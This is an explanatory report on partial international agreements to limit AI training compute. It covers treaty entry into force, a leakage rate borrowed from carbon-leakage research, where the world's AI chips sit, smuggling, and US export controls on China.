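# Minimum participation thresholds and leakage in partial international AI agreements

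## What a partial AI agreement is and what leakage means

An international agreement to limit AI development would commit states to cap the size or capability of the AI systems that developers build on their territory. No such cap is in force. Several groups have drafted or analysed such agreements, mainly because they worry that AI far more capable than today's could escape human control, start conflicts between major powers or help someone build a biological weapon. The leading developers work in a handful of countries. *Geopolitics of AI*, a page by the research group Epoch AI that tracks AI development by country, reports that the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else. An agreement could therefore take effect without a country that matters a great deal.

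Suppose a group of states caps AI training and one leading country stays out. Training inside the group falls. The country outside may carry on as planned, in which case the world trains less overall. Or developers may move their largest projects there, along with the money and some of the staff, so that the cap mostly relocates training instead of reducing it. The country outside may also slow down, because it had been copying results that the group no longer produces. The case for a partial agreement depends heavily on which of these happens and to what extent.

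A member is a state that the agreement binds, and a non-member is any other state. A holdout is a non-member with enough capacity to matter for the agreement's aim. A partial agreement is one that is in force but leaves out at least one major AI developer state. Some published scenarios are milder than this. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that the NATO states and China all sign a cap, and that the states left outside have much less, though not negligible, ability to build leading systems. Finke intends even this as a pessimistic assumption, since he expects the signatories to press everyone else to join. An agreement without the United States or without China would be a much harder test.

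### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Signing a treaty usually does not bind a state to it. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the rules for other treaties, negotiators first settle on a text and governments then sign it. Where the treaty calls for ratification, signing shows only that a state means to continue. The state must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A government that signed a cap on AI training and then rushed through a giant training project before ratifying could be accused of breaching that duty.

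A state formally consents to a treaty by ratifying it. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the gap between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the laws that the treaty requires. A state that did not sign can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

A treaty binds the states that have ratified it only once it enters into force. Treaties with many members commonly set a condition for this, which may be a number of ratifications, a share of some total, or a list of states that must ratify. This condition is the participation threshold. Writers on climate treaties call it a minimum participation clause, and the IPCC's *International Climate Change Agreements* (the IPCC is the United Nations panel that reviews climate research) describes it as the most obvious way treaties try to raise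 participation. Meeting the condition can take years. The Vienna Convention's text dates from May 1969, but the convention did not enter into force until January 1980.

If negotiators set no condition for entry into force, then under the Vienna Convention the treaty by default takes effect only once every state that took part in the negotiations has consented to be bound. A partial agreement therefore arises only if the drafters chose a threshold that the treaty could meet without the holdout, or if the holdout took no part in the negotiations.

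Once in force, the treaty itself binds an outside state only if that state accepts the obligation expressly and in writing. A treaty rule can also become customary law over time and apply more widely, but nobody designing an AI agreement could count on that happening soon. Members therefore cannot cap training in a holdout by writing the cap into their treaty. They can only change how they behave towards it, for instance by refusing to sell it chips or by offering it something for joining.

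Economists who model environmental treaties start from the fact that no institution can force a sovereign country to join. Participation therefore has to be voluntary and the agreement self-enforcing, as *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) sets out. In the standard model, an agreement is self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving and no non-member would do better by joining.

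### What an AI agreement would limit

The proposals discussed here limit compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. In practice, compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) lists as what a laboratory runs on. A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine how it behaves. Afterwards, the developer uses the same kind of chips to answer customers' requests, which is called inference. The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^24, which is a one followed by 24 zeros.

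In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned for years about the dangers of very advanced AI, released a full draft treaty. The treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. Members would also move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into declared facilities, restrict research into better training methods, and deny AI chips to non-member states. The draft aims for worldwide membership, and its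 commentary treats participation by both the United States and China as indispensable.

Scher and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. At the same speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft's ban begins, would take about two years. The largest known run that Epoch AI listed as of July 2026, for the model Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, or 500 times that level.

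The concern is what AI systems can do, so the MIRI team would prefer to limit capability directly. But nobody can reliably predict what a system will be able to do before it is trained. The team limits operations instead because they can be counted in advance.

### The leakage rate

Leakage is a rise in the restricted activity among non-members that the members' restraint causes. The idea comes from climate policy, and so does the usual way of measuring it. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. Put AI training in place of emissions and write L for the leakage rate:

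L = rise outside / cut inside

net cut = cut inside × (1 − L)

Say that members cut their training by 100 units, where a unit can be any fixed number of FLOP.

| Leakage rate | Cut inside | Rise outside | Change in the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100 | 15 | −85 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| 120% | 100 | 120 | +20 |

If members cut 100 units of the activity they agreed to limit, the worldwide total falls by 85 units at 15% leakage and by 40 at 60%. Above 100%, the agreement increases the total. This can happen because leakage includes new work as well as relocated projects. For example, a holdout might see the cap as its chance to take the lead and start large training runs that it would otherwise have put off.

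The leakage rate can also be negative. Gan models a follower country that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's discoveries. When the leader pauses, the follower catches up and has less left to absorb, so its progress from that source fades. If a holdout trained less as a result, the world total would fall by more than the members' own cut. At a rate of −10%, a cut of 100 units by members would reduce the world total by 110.

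Both the numerator and the denominator of the leakage rate need a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the agreement. The later IPCC definition, which the intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES reproduces in *leakage effect*, measures the reduction against a baseline and counts only the increases elsewhere that the policy induced. Needing a baseline is a serious practical problem for AI because the baseline moves so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose a holdout uses 10 units for training in the year before an agreement and 65 in the year after, while members cut 100. If the holdout's training would have grown fivefold anyway, to 50 units, the agreement caused only 15 units of the increase, and the leakage rate is 15%. Counting the whole 55-unit increase would give 55%. An error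 in the growth estimate could easily be larger than the leakage itself.

A second complication is that the same amount of training compute can pose different risks depending on how it is divided into runs, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted. A hundred runs of 10^24 FLOP use as many operations as one run of 10^26 FLOP, but a cap on run size is meant to prevent the single large run. Anyone quoting a leakage rate for AI would therefore have to state whether it covers all training or only runs above the cap. Even an accurate rate measures only how much training takes place, which is only part of what determines the risk.

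### Free riding, cheating and catching up

A non-member can free ride on an agreement without causing any leakage. A state that trains exactly as much as it would have without the agreement causes no leakage, but it still benefits from whatever safety the members' restraint provides while bearing none of the burden. Leakage makes the members' position worse because it undermines their efforts, as Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* points out for environmental treaties. In the example above, pure free riding leaves the members' full reduction of 100 units intact.

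Writers use "free riding" in different ways. Finus (2004), in a glossary for the literature on environmental treaties, applies the term both to staying out of a treaty and to breaking its rules as a member. Barrett argues that free riding can persist even when every country has joined, if the treaty requires so little that all of them contribute too little. He also distinguishes free riders from countries that stay out because they have no interest in the good that the treaty protects. This distinction could matter for AI, because a government that sincerely believes the dangers are imaginary does not think it is getting anything for free, and it may regard a penalty for staying out as coercion.

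Cheating is a breach by a member, and it affects the denominator of the leakage rate, the cut inside the agreement, rather than the numerator, the increase outside. Suppose members report cutting training by 100 units but secretly keep 30 of them going, while training outside rises by 15. Based on the reports, the leakage rate would be 15% and the net cut 85 units. In fact, members have cut only 70 units, so the leakage rate is about 21% and the world total has fallen by only 55. Inspectors might find the hidden 30 units in members' data centres, whereas leakage can happen openly without breaking any rule.

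The line between leakage and cheating depends partly on the treaty's wording. In a post about states outside its proposed agreement, MIRI warns that a member might secretly move its research to a non-member's territory, where nobody is monitoring it. That would be cheating as well as extra activity outside the agreement. MIRI's draft also makes it unlawful for members' citizens and companies to fund, staff, teach or equip banned research anywhere in the world. A company that moved its laboratory to a non-member state to continue such research would be breaking the law under this draft, but would be causing leakage under a treaty without that rule.

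A holdout can also catch up with the members without any leakage. Finke describes a state outside the agreement that starts well behind, then acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit, which puts it roughly level with the leading members. Because the cap holds the members roughly in place, a state that keeps growing at its old pace will eventually reach them. This is a problem for the members, but it would arise even if the agreement had caused no chips or researchers to move.

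### How AI work could move

Four routes come up repeatedly in discussions of AI agreements, and MIRI describes versions of each.

- **Chips and data centres:** developers could build or rent computing capacity in a non-member, and chip makers could sell there what members no longer buy.
- **Researchers:** the number of people who can advance the leading systems is fairly small, so even a few who relocated could noticeably strengthen a holdout's programme.
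- **Know-how:** a non-member could use methods that members' researchers have published, or copy models that their companies have released, without anyone having to move.
- **Customers and investment:** companies in non-members, free of the costs of compliance, could undercut their rivals inside the agreement and attract the buyers and money that pay for further training.

Some of this resembles carbon leakage. The IPCC describes production moving to regions with looser rules when energy becomes more expensive at home, and fuel use rising elsewhere when lower demand in the acting countries reduces the world price. Data centres could move in the same way, and if members buy fewer chips, lower prices could increase chip use elsewhere. The departure of a few highly skilled people has no obvious equivalent in steel or cement production.

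## How much carbon leakage studies have found, and why they disagree

Nobody can yet measure leakage from a cap on AI training, but economists have been estimating carbon leakage since the early 1990s. Their results range from below zero to 130%, though most model estimates for large groups of countries lie between about 5% and 25%. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different quantities under the name "leakage".

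### Three channels

When a group of countries puts a price on carbon dioxide emissions, steel and cement from those countries become more expensive, and some buyers switch to foreign suppliers. Economists call this the competitiveness channel. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, describe a fast form, in which existing plants at home cut output and foreign plants raise theirs, and a slow form, in which companies stop renewing their plants at home and build new ones abroad.

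The fuel-price channel works even if no factory moves. The acting countries burn less coal, oil and gas, the world price of these fuels drops, and people elsewhere burn more. A lot depends on the fuel producers. If they extract as much as before, the price falls until somebody burns the fuel, whereas if they cut back, leakage is smaller. In models that include both channels, fuel prices usually account for the larger part of the leakage, according to Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*

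Leakage can be negative if a carbon price leads companies to develop cleaner methods that spread abroad and reduce emissions there too. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues model how this could happen inside a multinational company. At a low carbon price, cleaner methods are not worth the investment, and the company just shifts a little production abroad. At a higher price, it invests and uses the new methods in all its plants, which makes leakage negative. At a very high price, so little production remains at home that the investment no longer pays, and leakage turns positive again.

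There is little direct evidence for the technology channel. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews research on schemes that cap emissions and let companies trade permits, and it includes no after-the-fact measurement of this channel. The closest evidence in the review is from Japan, where companies under the Tokyo and Saitama schemes cut emissions at their unregulated sites as well as their regulated ones.

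### What the models predict

Most predictions of leakage come from computable general equilibrium models, which simulate the world economy as a set of markets whose prices adjust until supply equals demand. The modeller runs the simulation with and without the carbon policy and compares emissions abroad. The run without the policy is the baseline, which the modeller assumes rather than estimates.

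Branger and Quirion collected 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies dated 2004 to 2012. Without countermeasures, leakage ranged from 2% to 41%, with a typical range of 5% to 25% and a mean of 14%. All the studies also modelled a border carbon adjustment, which charges importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods and sometimes gives exporters a rebate. With the adjustment, the typical range was −5% to 15% and the mean was 6%. Holding other assumptions constant, Branger and Quirion found that the adjustment lowered leakage by about 6 percentage points. Some leakage remained in most whole-economy models, because a charge on imported steel does not stop people abroad from buying cheaper coal.

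The similarity of these results is weaker evidence than it would be if the 310 estimates were independent. Nearly all the whole-economy models use the same trade database. Branger and Quirion also point out that modellers compare their results with earlier work and can adjust their settings if a result looks odd.

Both reviews find that leakage falls as more countries take part, but their estimates of how fast differ. Branger and Quirion's statistical model predicts 17% leakage if Europe acts alone (margin of error 7% to 27%) and 10% if China and the industrialised countries other than Russia act together (−3% to 22%), so the ranges overlap heavily. They find that covering another 10% of world emissions lowers the leakage rate by little more than 1 percentage point. Chen and colleagues, using 217 estimates from 25 modelling studies, put the same effect at nearly 5 points.

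Chen and colleagues report a higher average, 27%, and a wider range, from −8% to 90%. Their sample includes schemes run by individual US states and models that cover only the energy sector or a single industry. They find that whole-economy models give lower leakage rates than other models, while Branger and Quirion found the reverse. Because the two reviews disagree on something this basic, neither average deserves much weight as a forecast for a new policy.

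Leakage is much higher when a single small country acts alone. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart, 2020) estimates a leakage rate of around 70% for a carbon tax only in Denmark.

The best-known estimate above 100% comes from Babiker (2005), in *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, where leakage reached 130% in the most extreme case. Babiker assumed that a few large companies dominate each energy-intensive industry and react to one another's decisions. He also assumed increasing returns to scale, meaning that a company's average cost falls as it produces more. A small cost disadvantage can then grow, because a company that loses sales produces less, which raises its average cost and loses it more sales. In *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, Misch and Wingender (2021) note that other assumptions about market structure, and about how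 easily buyers switch between countries' products, brought leakage down to 25%.

Relocation alone can push leakage above 100% only if the foreign plants emit more per tonne of product than the domestic plants did, or if total output grows. Changes in fuel markets can also push leakage above 100%. Chen and colleagues cite Daubanes, Henriet and Schubert, who estimated a 42% rate but warned that the total could exceed 100% if it included the effects of extra American coal exports and greater gas production worldwide.

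Babiker's result is an outlier in climate research, but his assumptions are worth considering for AI because a few developers dominate the training of the most capable models, and they incur much of a model's cost before the first customer uses it.

### What researchers measured afterwards

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, is a rough counterpart to a partial AI agreement because it set binding targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Union but none for China or India, and the United States never ratified it. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) tested whether the protocol had shifted emissions through trade. Using data on trade among 40 countries in 12 industries from 1995 to 2007, they estimated the carbon emitted in producing the traded goods and their inputs. They then examined how these emissions changed when only one of two trading partners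 took on a target.

The carbon embodied in committed countries' imports from uncommitted countries was about 8% higher than it would otherwise have been, and the carbon intensity of those imports was about 3% higher. The evidence was solid in at least five of the twelve industries, including basic metals and paper, but textiles and wood products seemed unaffected.

The 8% figure compares imports with imports, whereas a leakage rate compares them with the emissions that the committed countries cut. Misch and Wingender report that Aichele and Felbermayr later combined their trade results with an estimate of the domestic cuts and got a leakage rate of around 40%. That number is controversial because a Kyoto target applied to a whole country, so something else that affected the country at the same time could explain the change. One obvious possibility is China's export boom after it joined the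 World Trade Organization in 2001.

Research on the European Union's emissions trading system has mostly found no leakage through trade. The system began in 2005 and covers some 14,000 power stations and industrial sites. In *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, Naegele and Zaklan (2019) looked at both the value of traded goods and the carbon embodied in them. They found no evidence of leakage with any of four measures of how strict the policy was.

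Dechezleprêtre and colleagues instead studied emissions within companies, using data from 2007 to 2014 on 1,122 multinationals, of which 261 were subject to the European system. Multinationals should find it easier than other companies to shift production because they already have plants in several countries. If regulated companies were moving emissions out of Europe, Europe's share of their total emissions should have fallen faster than at unregulated companies. It did not, and the researchers could rule out a leakage rate above 14%. Regulated companies also cut their emissions outside Europe. But the method cannot detect leakage that occurs when a European company loses customers to a foreign rival, because it only tracks emissions within each company.

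After-the-fact studies find leakage most clearly in investment. According to Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, Borghesi and co-authors found that the European system slightly increased the number of new foreign subsidiaries that Italian companies opened, and had a larger effect on how much those companies' foreign subsidiaries produced. Koch and Basse Mama also found more outward investment by German companies, but mainly among a small group with relatively little capital tied up in plant.

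The studies that Chen and colleagues pooled found that companies under regional carbon-pricing pilot schemes in China moved investment to areas without them within about three years, at an average carbon price of only $5 a tonne. Those results mostly concern numbers of subsidiaries and amounts of investment, so they show that leakage occurred but don't give a leakage rate.

American electricity is another exception. Some states cap power-station emissions while their neighbours do not, and utilities can buy power from across the state line. In one model of California's scheme, leakage was 45%. Chen and colleagues pooled measurements from American state schemes and found a small but statistically significant rise in coal-fired generation outside the regulated areas. The estimated rise in other generation, mostly gas, was larger but not statistically significant.

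### Estimating the rate from energy prices

Misch and Wingender, two economists at the International Monetary Fund, suspected that earlier researchers had found little leakage because carbon prices had varied little. They instead used energy prices, which vary much more across countries and industries, largely because of taxes. Their data covered 38 countries and 21 sectors from 2005 to 2015. When energy prices in a sector rose by 1%, its emissions fell by about 0.52% and the carbon embodied in its exports fell by about 0.32%, while imports barely changed.

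They calculated the leakage rate by adding the carbon in lost exports to the carbon in extra imports and dividing the sum by the domestic cut in emissions. For the United States, a 1% rise in energy prices lowers domestic emissions by about 14.5 million tonnes. It also lowers the carbon in exports by 0.8 million tonnes and raises the carbon in imports by 0.2 million, so the leakage rate is about 7%. The table shows how closely their results follow a country's dependence on exports. The middle column is calculated from their figures.

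| Country or group | Carbon in exports, as a share of domestic emissions | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9% | 7% |
| China | 22% | 14% |
| 14 EU countries and the UK, as one bloc | 22% | 15% |
| Germany | 34% | 22% |
| Austria | 57% | 38% |
| Luxembourg | 65% | 44% |

The average across the 38 countries was 25%. The bloc has a lower rate than Germany or Austria alone because production that moves from one member to another no longer counts as leakage. Misch and Wingender had too little data to estimate each country's response separately, so they applied the same percentages to all of them. The differences between countries in the table therefore reflect their trade patterns, and Luxembourg's 44% is not an observed leakage rate.

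Their method also assumes that foreign producers replace all the carbon in lost exports, which may raise the estimates, and it leaves out the fuel-price channel, which lowers them.

Two papers from the OECD give lower typical figures. Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2024), in *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk of carbon leakage*, studied aluminium, cement and steel plants in 140 countries, using a dataset built from satellite observations. They found that a carbon price increase of $1 a tonne cut emissions at cement and steel plants by 1.3%. In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, they estimated that leakage through trade offset about 13% of the cuts.

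*How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) covered 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. It found a median leakage rate of about 3% and a mean of 14%, so a minority of sectors and countries leaked far more than the rest. Leakage was especially high in small open economies and in basic metals. Carbon taxes and permit trading raised both the volume and the carbon intensity of imports, while support for clean technology tended to lower their carbon intensity.

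### The European border charge

The European Union has started to apply a border charge like those modellers had simulated. Importers had to report the carbon emitted in making certain goods from October 2023 and became liable for payment on goods imported from January 2026. Clausing, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *The global effects of carbon border adjustment mechanisms*, list three reasons policymakers give for such charges: protecting domestic industry, reducing leakage and encouraging other countries to tax carbon.

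Researchers cannot yet measure the effect of the EU's carbon border charge on leakage with any confidence. Importers need not hand over their first certificates until 30 September 2027, according to ICAP, an international forum on emissions trading. Producers in the affected European industries still receive most of their free permits, which the EU is reducing by only 2.5% a year in 2026 and 2027. In mid-January 2026, analysts at S&P Global (2026) thought it was too early to see an effect on trade. They found no strong sign that importers had rushed goods in before the charge began. Steel and fertiliser imports dropped in the first week of the year and appeared to recover in the second.

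The EU's carbon border charge is small for most trade. Dolphin (2026), in a working paper for the European Central Bank, calculates that it adds about 0.1% to the value of EU imports on average, although the effect on iron, steel and aluminium could be sizeable. The charge will probably stop only part of the leakage. Campolmi, Fadinger and colleagues (2024) explain that it applies to just five industries and accepts standard values in place of measured emissions, because the carbon emitted in making a product is very hard to measure.

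### Why models and measurements differ

The policies that researchers could observe were mild. In its first three phases, the European system gave vulnerable industries generous free permits. Across the plants that Teusch and colleagues studied, the average carbon price was $1.40 a tonne in January 2015 and only $11 at the end of 2021. Modellers, by contrast, usually assume a substantial cut in the acting countries' emissions, most often 20%. Finding no leakage at a few dollars a tonne is weak evidence of what would happen at $100, and Dechezleprêtre and colleagues limit their conclusion to modest price differences.

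But mild policy cannot be the whole explanation. The Chinese pilots drove investment away at a carbon price of $5 a tonne, and Chen and colleagues found no tendency for higher carbon prices to produce higher leakage rates across the models they reviewed.

Probably the more important reason is that the two kinds of research cover different channels. Studies that measure leakage through trade compare regulated countries or companies with unregulated ones. That comparison cannot pick up the fuel-price channel, because a fall in the world price of coal affects both groups. If more than half of the 14% average in the models comes from fuel prices, then less than 7% comes from trade. That would be close to the 3% median that Hemmerlé and colleagues measured and well within the limit that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues set. On this reading, the models and the measurements mostly agree about trade,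 but the fuel-price channel, which worries modellers most, has never been tested well.

A steel plant can run for decades, so a study covering eight years will capture only a few decisions about where to build the next one. Many models keep capital fixed within each country, which excludes investment leakage. Both the empirical studies and the models could therefore underestimate the leakage that happens slowly, as companies build new plants in other countries.

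### What keeps carbon leakage well below 100%

Heavy industry cannot easily move, because a company that has paid for a blast furnace will usually keep running it as long as the price of steel covers the running costs, including the carbon price. Most of the German companies that expanded abroad had less capital tied up in plant. Checking whether the same applies to AI would require knowing how much of a developer's computing capacity is fixed in place and how soon the developer would replace it anyway, since moving to another country is cheapest when equipment is due for replacement.

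Transport costs protect local producers. Cement is heavy and cheap, so shipping it far can cost more than the carbon price saves. Aichele and Felbermayr note that moving production to escape regulation matters most when trade costs are low and falling. American electricity fits that pattern, because power crosses a state line almost as easily as it moves within a state. Leakage in AI would probably depend partly on how much expense and delay customers inside an agreement would face in using a model that a company trained or runs outside it.

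Energy is also a small share of most manufacturers' costs. If energy makes up 5% of a company's costs and a carbon price raises its energy bill by a fifth, total costs rise by 1%, which is rarely enough to justify moving. A comparison with AI has to consider the type of rule as well as the size of the bill. A company can pay a carbon price and stay where it is, but a developer can't pay to train above a hard cap, so staying costs it whatever it would have earned from the larger model.

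Carbon leakage is also lower when the acting countries account for more of the world's emissions. The AI equivalent is the members' share of the world's AI computing capacity and of the ability to expand it. Leakage is lower, too, when fuel producers respond to weaker demand by extracting less. The AI equivalent is whether chip makers that lost sales in member countries would cut production or sell the same chips to non-members at a lower price.

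## Whether training compute would move to non-members

Nobody has measured a leakage rate for AI training. A developer that wanted to escape a cap would need advanced chips, a site with enough electricity, and an owner willing to sell or rent to it. Whether it could find these outside the agreement depends mostly on which states stay out. A country that can't make advanced chips could take in only a little displaced training if members stopped supplying it, whereas the United States, as a non-member, could take in most of it.

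### Where the chips are and who owns them

Using customs records, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share at 75%, the Chinese share at 15% and the European Union's at 5%.

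Ownership of compute differs from its location, because companies often build data centres outside their home country. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts China's share of ownership at 11.5% by electricity use but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the speed of the chips being counted. Chinese chips do less computing for the same power, so the 5% figure is the better guide to training capacity.

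That 5% excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. China would then have held around 9% of the world's compute, close to the estimate by location.

The companies that train the leading models often own few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. An agreement's drafters would therefore have to decide whom the cap binds. If it covers only training on members' territory, an American cloud company could host a run above the cap at its data centre in a non-member country. If it also covers what members' companies do abroad, and the United States is a member, it applies to the 71% wherever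 those chips are located.

### The chip supply chain

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that only a few firms or countries can perform. AI chips have at least four.

| Step | Main companies | Home state |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chip | Nvidia, with Google, AMD and Amazon well behind | United States |
| Fabricating the processor | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Building the most precise lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
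| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |

TSMC manufactures chips that other companies design. Its chips provide almost all the computing power behind notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and MIRI adds that TSMC makes nearly all of these processors at only a couple of plants. Etching the smallest transistors requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML builds. High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it working.

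China has got furthest with chip design. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, has overtaken Nvidia as the country's largest source of computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed. This is partly because Nvidia's official exports to China had paused.

Huawei is still small worldwide. Its chips are slower than Nvidia's and it makes far fewer of them, so it produces roughly 25 times less total compute (Somala and Bye, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026). Huawei plans large improvements by 2030, but Epoch AI estimates that its output could fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China is trying to build its own version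 of every step in the table, but MIRI describes progress as slow.

### How compute could reach a non-member

Developers could shift most of their capacity abroad without moving any existing chips, because so much of that capacity is new. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so about 62% of it was less than a year old. A cloud company that grew at that pace and installed all its new chips in another country would have most of its capacity there after twelve months.

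The need for new buildings and power supply would slow a move of training compute to non-members. Europe 2031 notes that large AI data centres take years to build, and assumes that if Europe had decided in 2026 to host much more compute, most of the extra capacity would have arrived in 2030 or 2031. Non-members that already had sites under way could add capacity sooner. Developers have announced a 5-gigawatt project in the United Arab Emirates and projects totalling 5 gigawatts in India, though some of these may never be finished. AI data centres worldwide had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026.

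Renting is much quicker. Chinese companies that could not buy the best Nvidia chips have rented them in Southeast Asia, which was generally legal until November 2026 as long as the owner of the chips and its parent company were based outside China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes the largest known case. Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, and rented capacity to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald estimates that mainland China had received only about 40,000 Nvidia H200 chips under the licences the United States began to allow in December 2025.

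Resale and smuggling are harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. Epoch AI arrived at about 530,000 by tracking chips that left legitimate channels and about 700,000 by tracking sales inside China. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.

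Official cases and trade statistics at least confirm that the quantities are large. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, and allege in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China in two months of 2025. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The Megaspeed case is less clear. Nvidia's auditors at first could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips, but Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them. The US Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed, which denies smuggling.

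A non-member could also make its own chips, but so far only China does this on a significant scale, and its domestic production has not replaced imports.

Chips that members stop buying could also go to non-members, much as coal does when some countries burn less of it and its price falls. Suppose chip makers sell 100 units a year, 80 to members and 20 to non-members, and members then buy 30 fewer. If the makers keep producing 100 and sell the spare 30 to non-members, those sales offset the members' entire reduction. If members forbid those sales, the makers have to cut production or find other buyers in member countries.

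Training compute might move to non-members even if chip prices didn't fall. Demand already exceeds supply, and Europe 2031 describes chip makers as working close to full capacity regardless of where the chips go next, so non-members would probably buy any chips that members gave up at the current price. But members may not give up many, because a cap on the size of training runs leaves them free to use the same hardware for inference, and they might keep buying nearly as much as before.

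### What export controls on China have done

American controls on chip exports are the closest thing to an experiment. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records, and it tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it also required licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. It lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the American controls further by having officials consider sales of H200-class chips case by case instead of presuming refusal.

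The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but how much is uncertain. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors because of the controls, a domestic chip industry that is still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without the controls, so there is no baseline for isolating their effect.

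Much of the demand shifted to chips that were rented abroad or smuggled. Grunewald estimates that these together make up almost half of the compute available to Chinese companies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of possible American policy, implies a similar figure. It estimates that American compute will be about 6 times what is available to Chinese firms in 2027, but 12 times if the United States strictly enforces its rules on renting and smuggling and also withdraws the H200 licences. If the American total is about the same in both cases, these changes would halve the compute available to Chinese firms.

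The controls also gave China's own chip makers a protected market. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) describes how Huawei and other local companies overtook Nvidia there. Opponents of the controls, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that tighter rules would only push China to become self-sufficient sooner. This argument has some merit, but Huawei still produces far less than Nvidia, so domestic chips have replaced only part of the supply the controls cut off.

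Regulators took years to address the offshore routes. In May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance that a company headquartered in China needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it takes delivery. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* described this as closing a gap that had let Chinese firms buy through subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia, while Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) described it as confirming a rule that had applied all along. Under either reading, Chinese firms could still legally rent remote access to the chips. In August the department was still mapping how they did so, according to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026). The release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had drawn attention to the practice.

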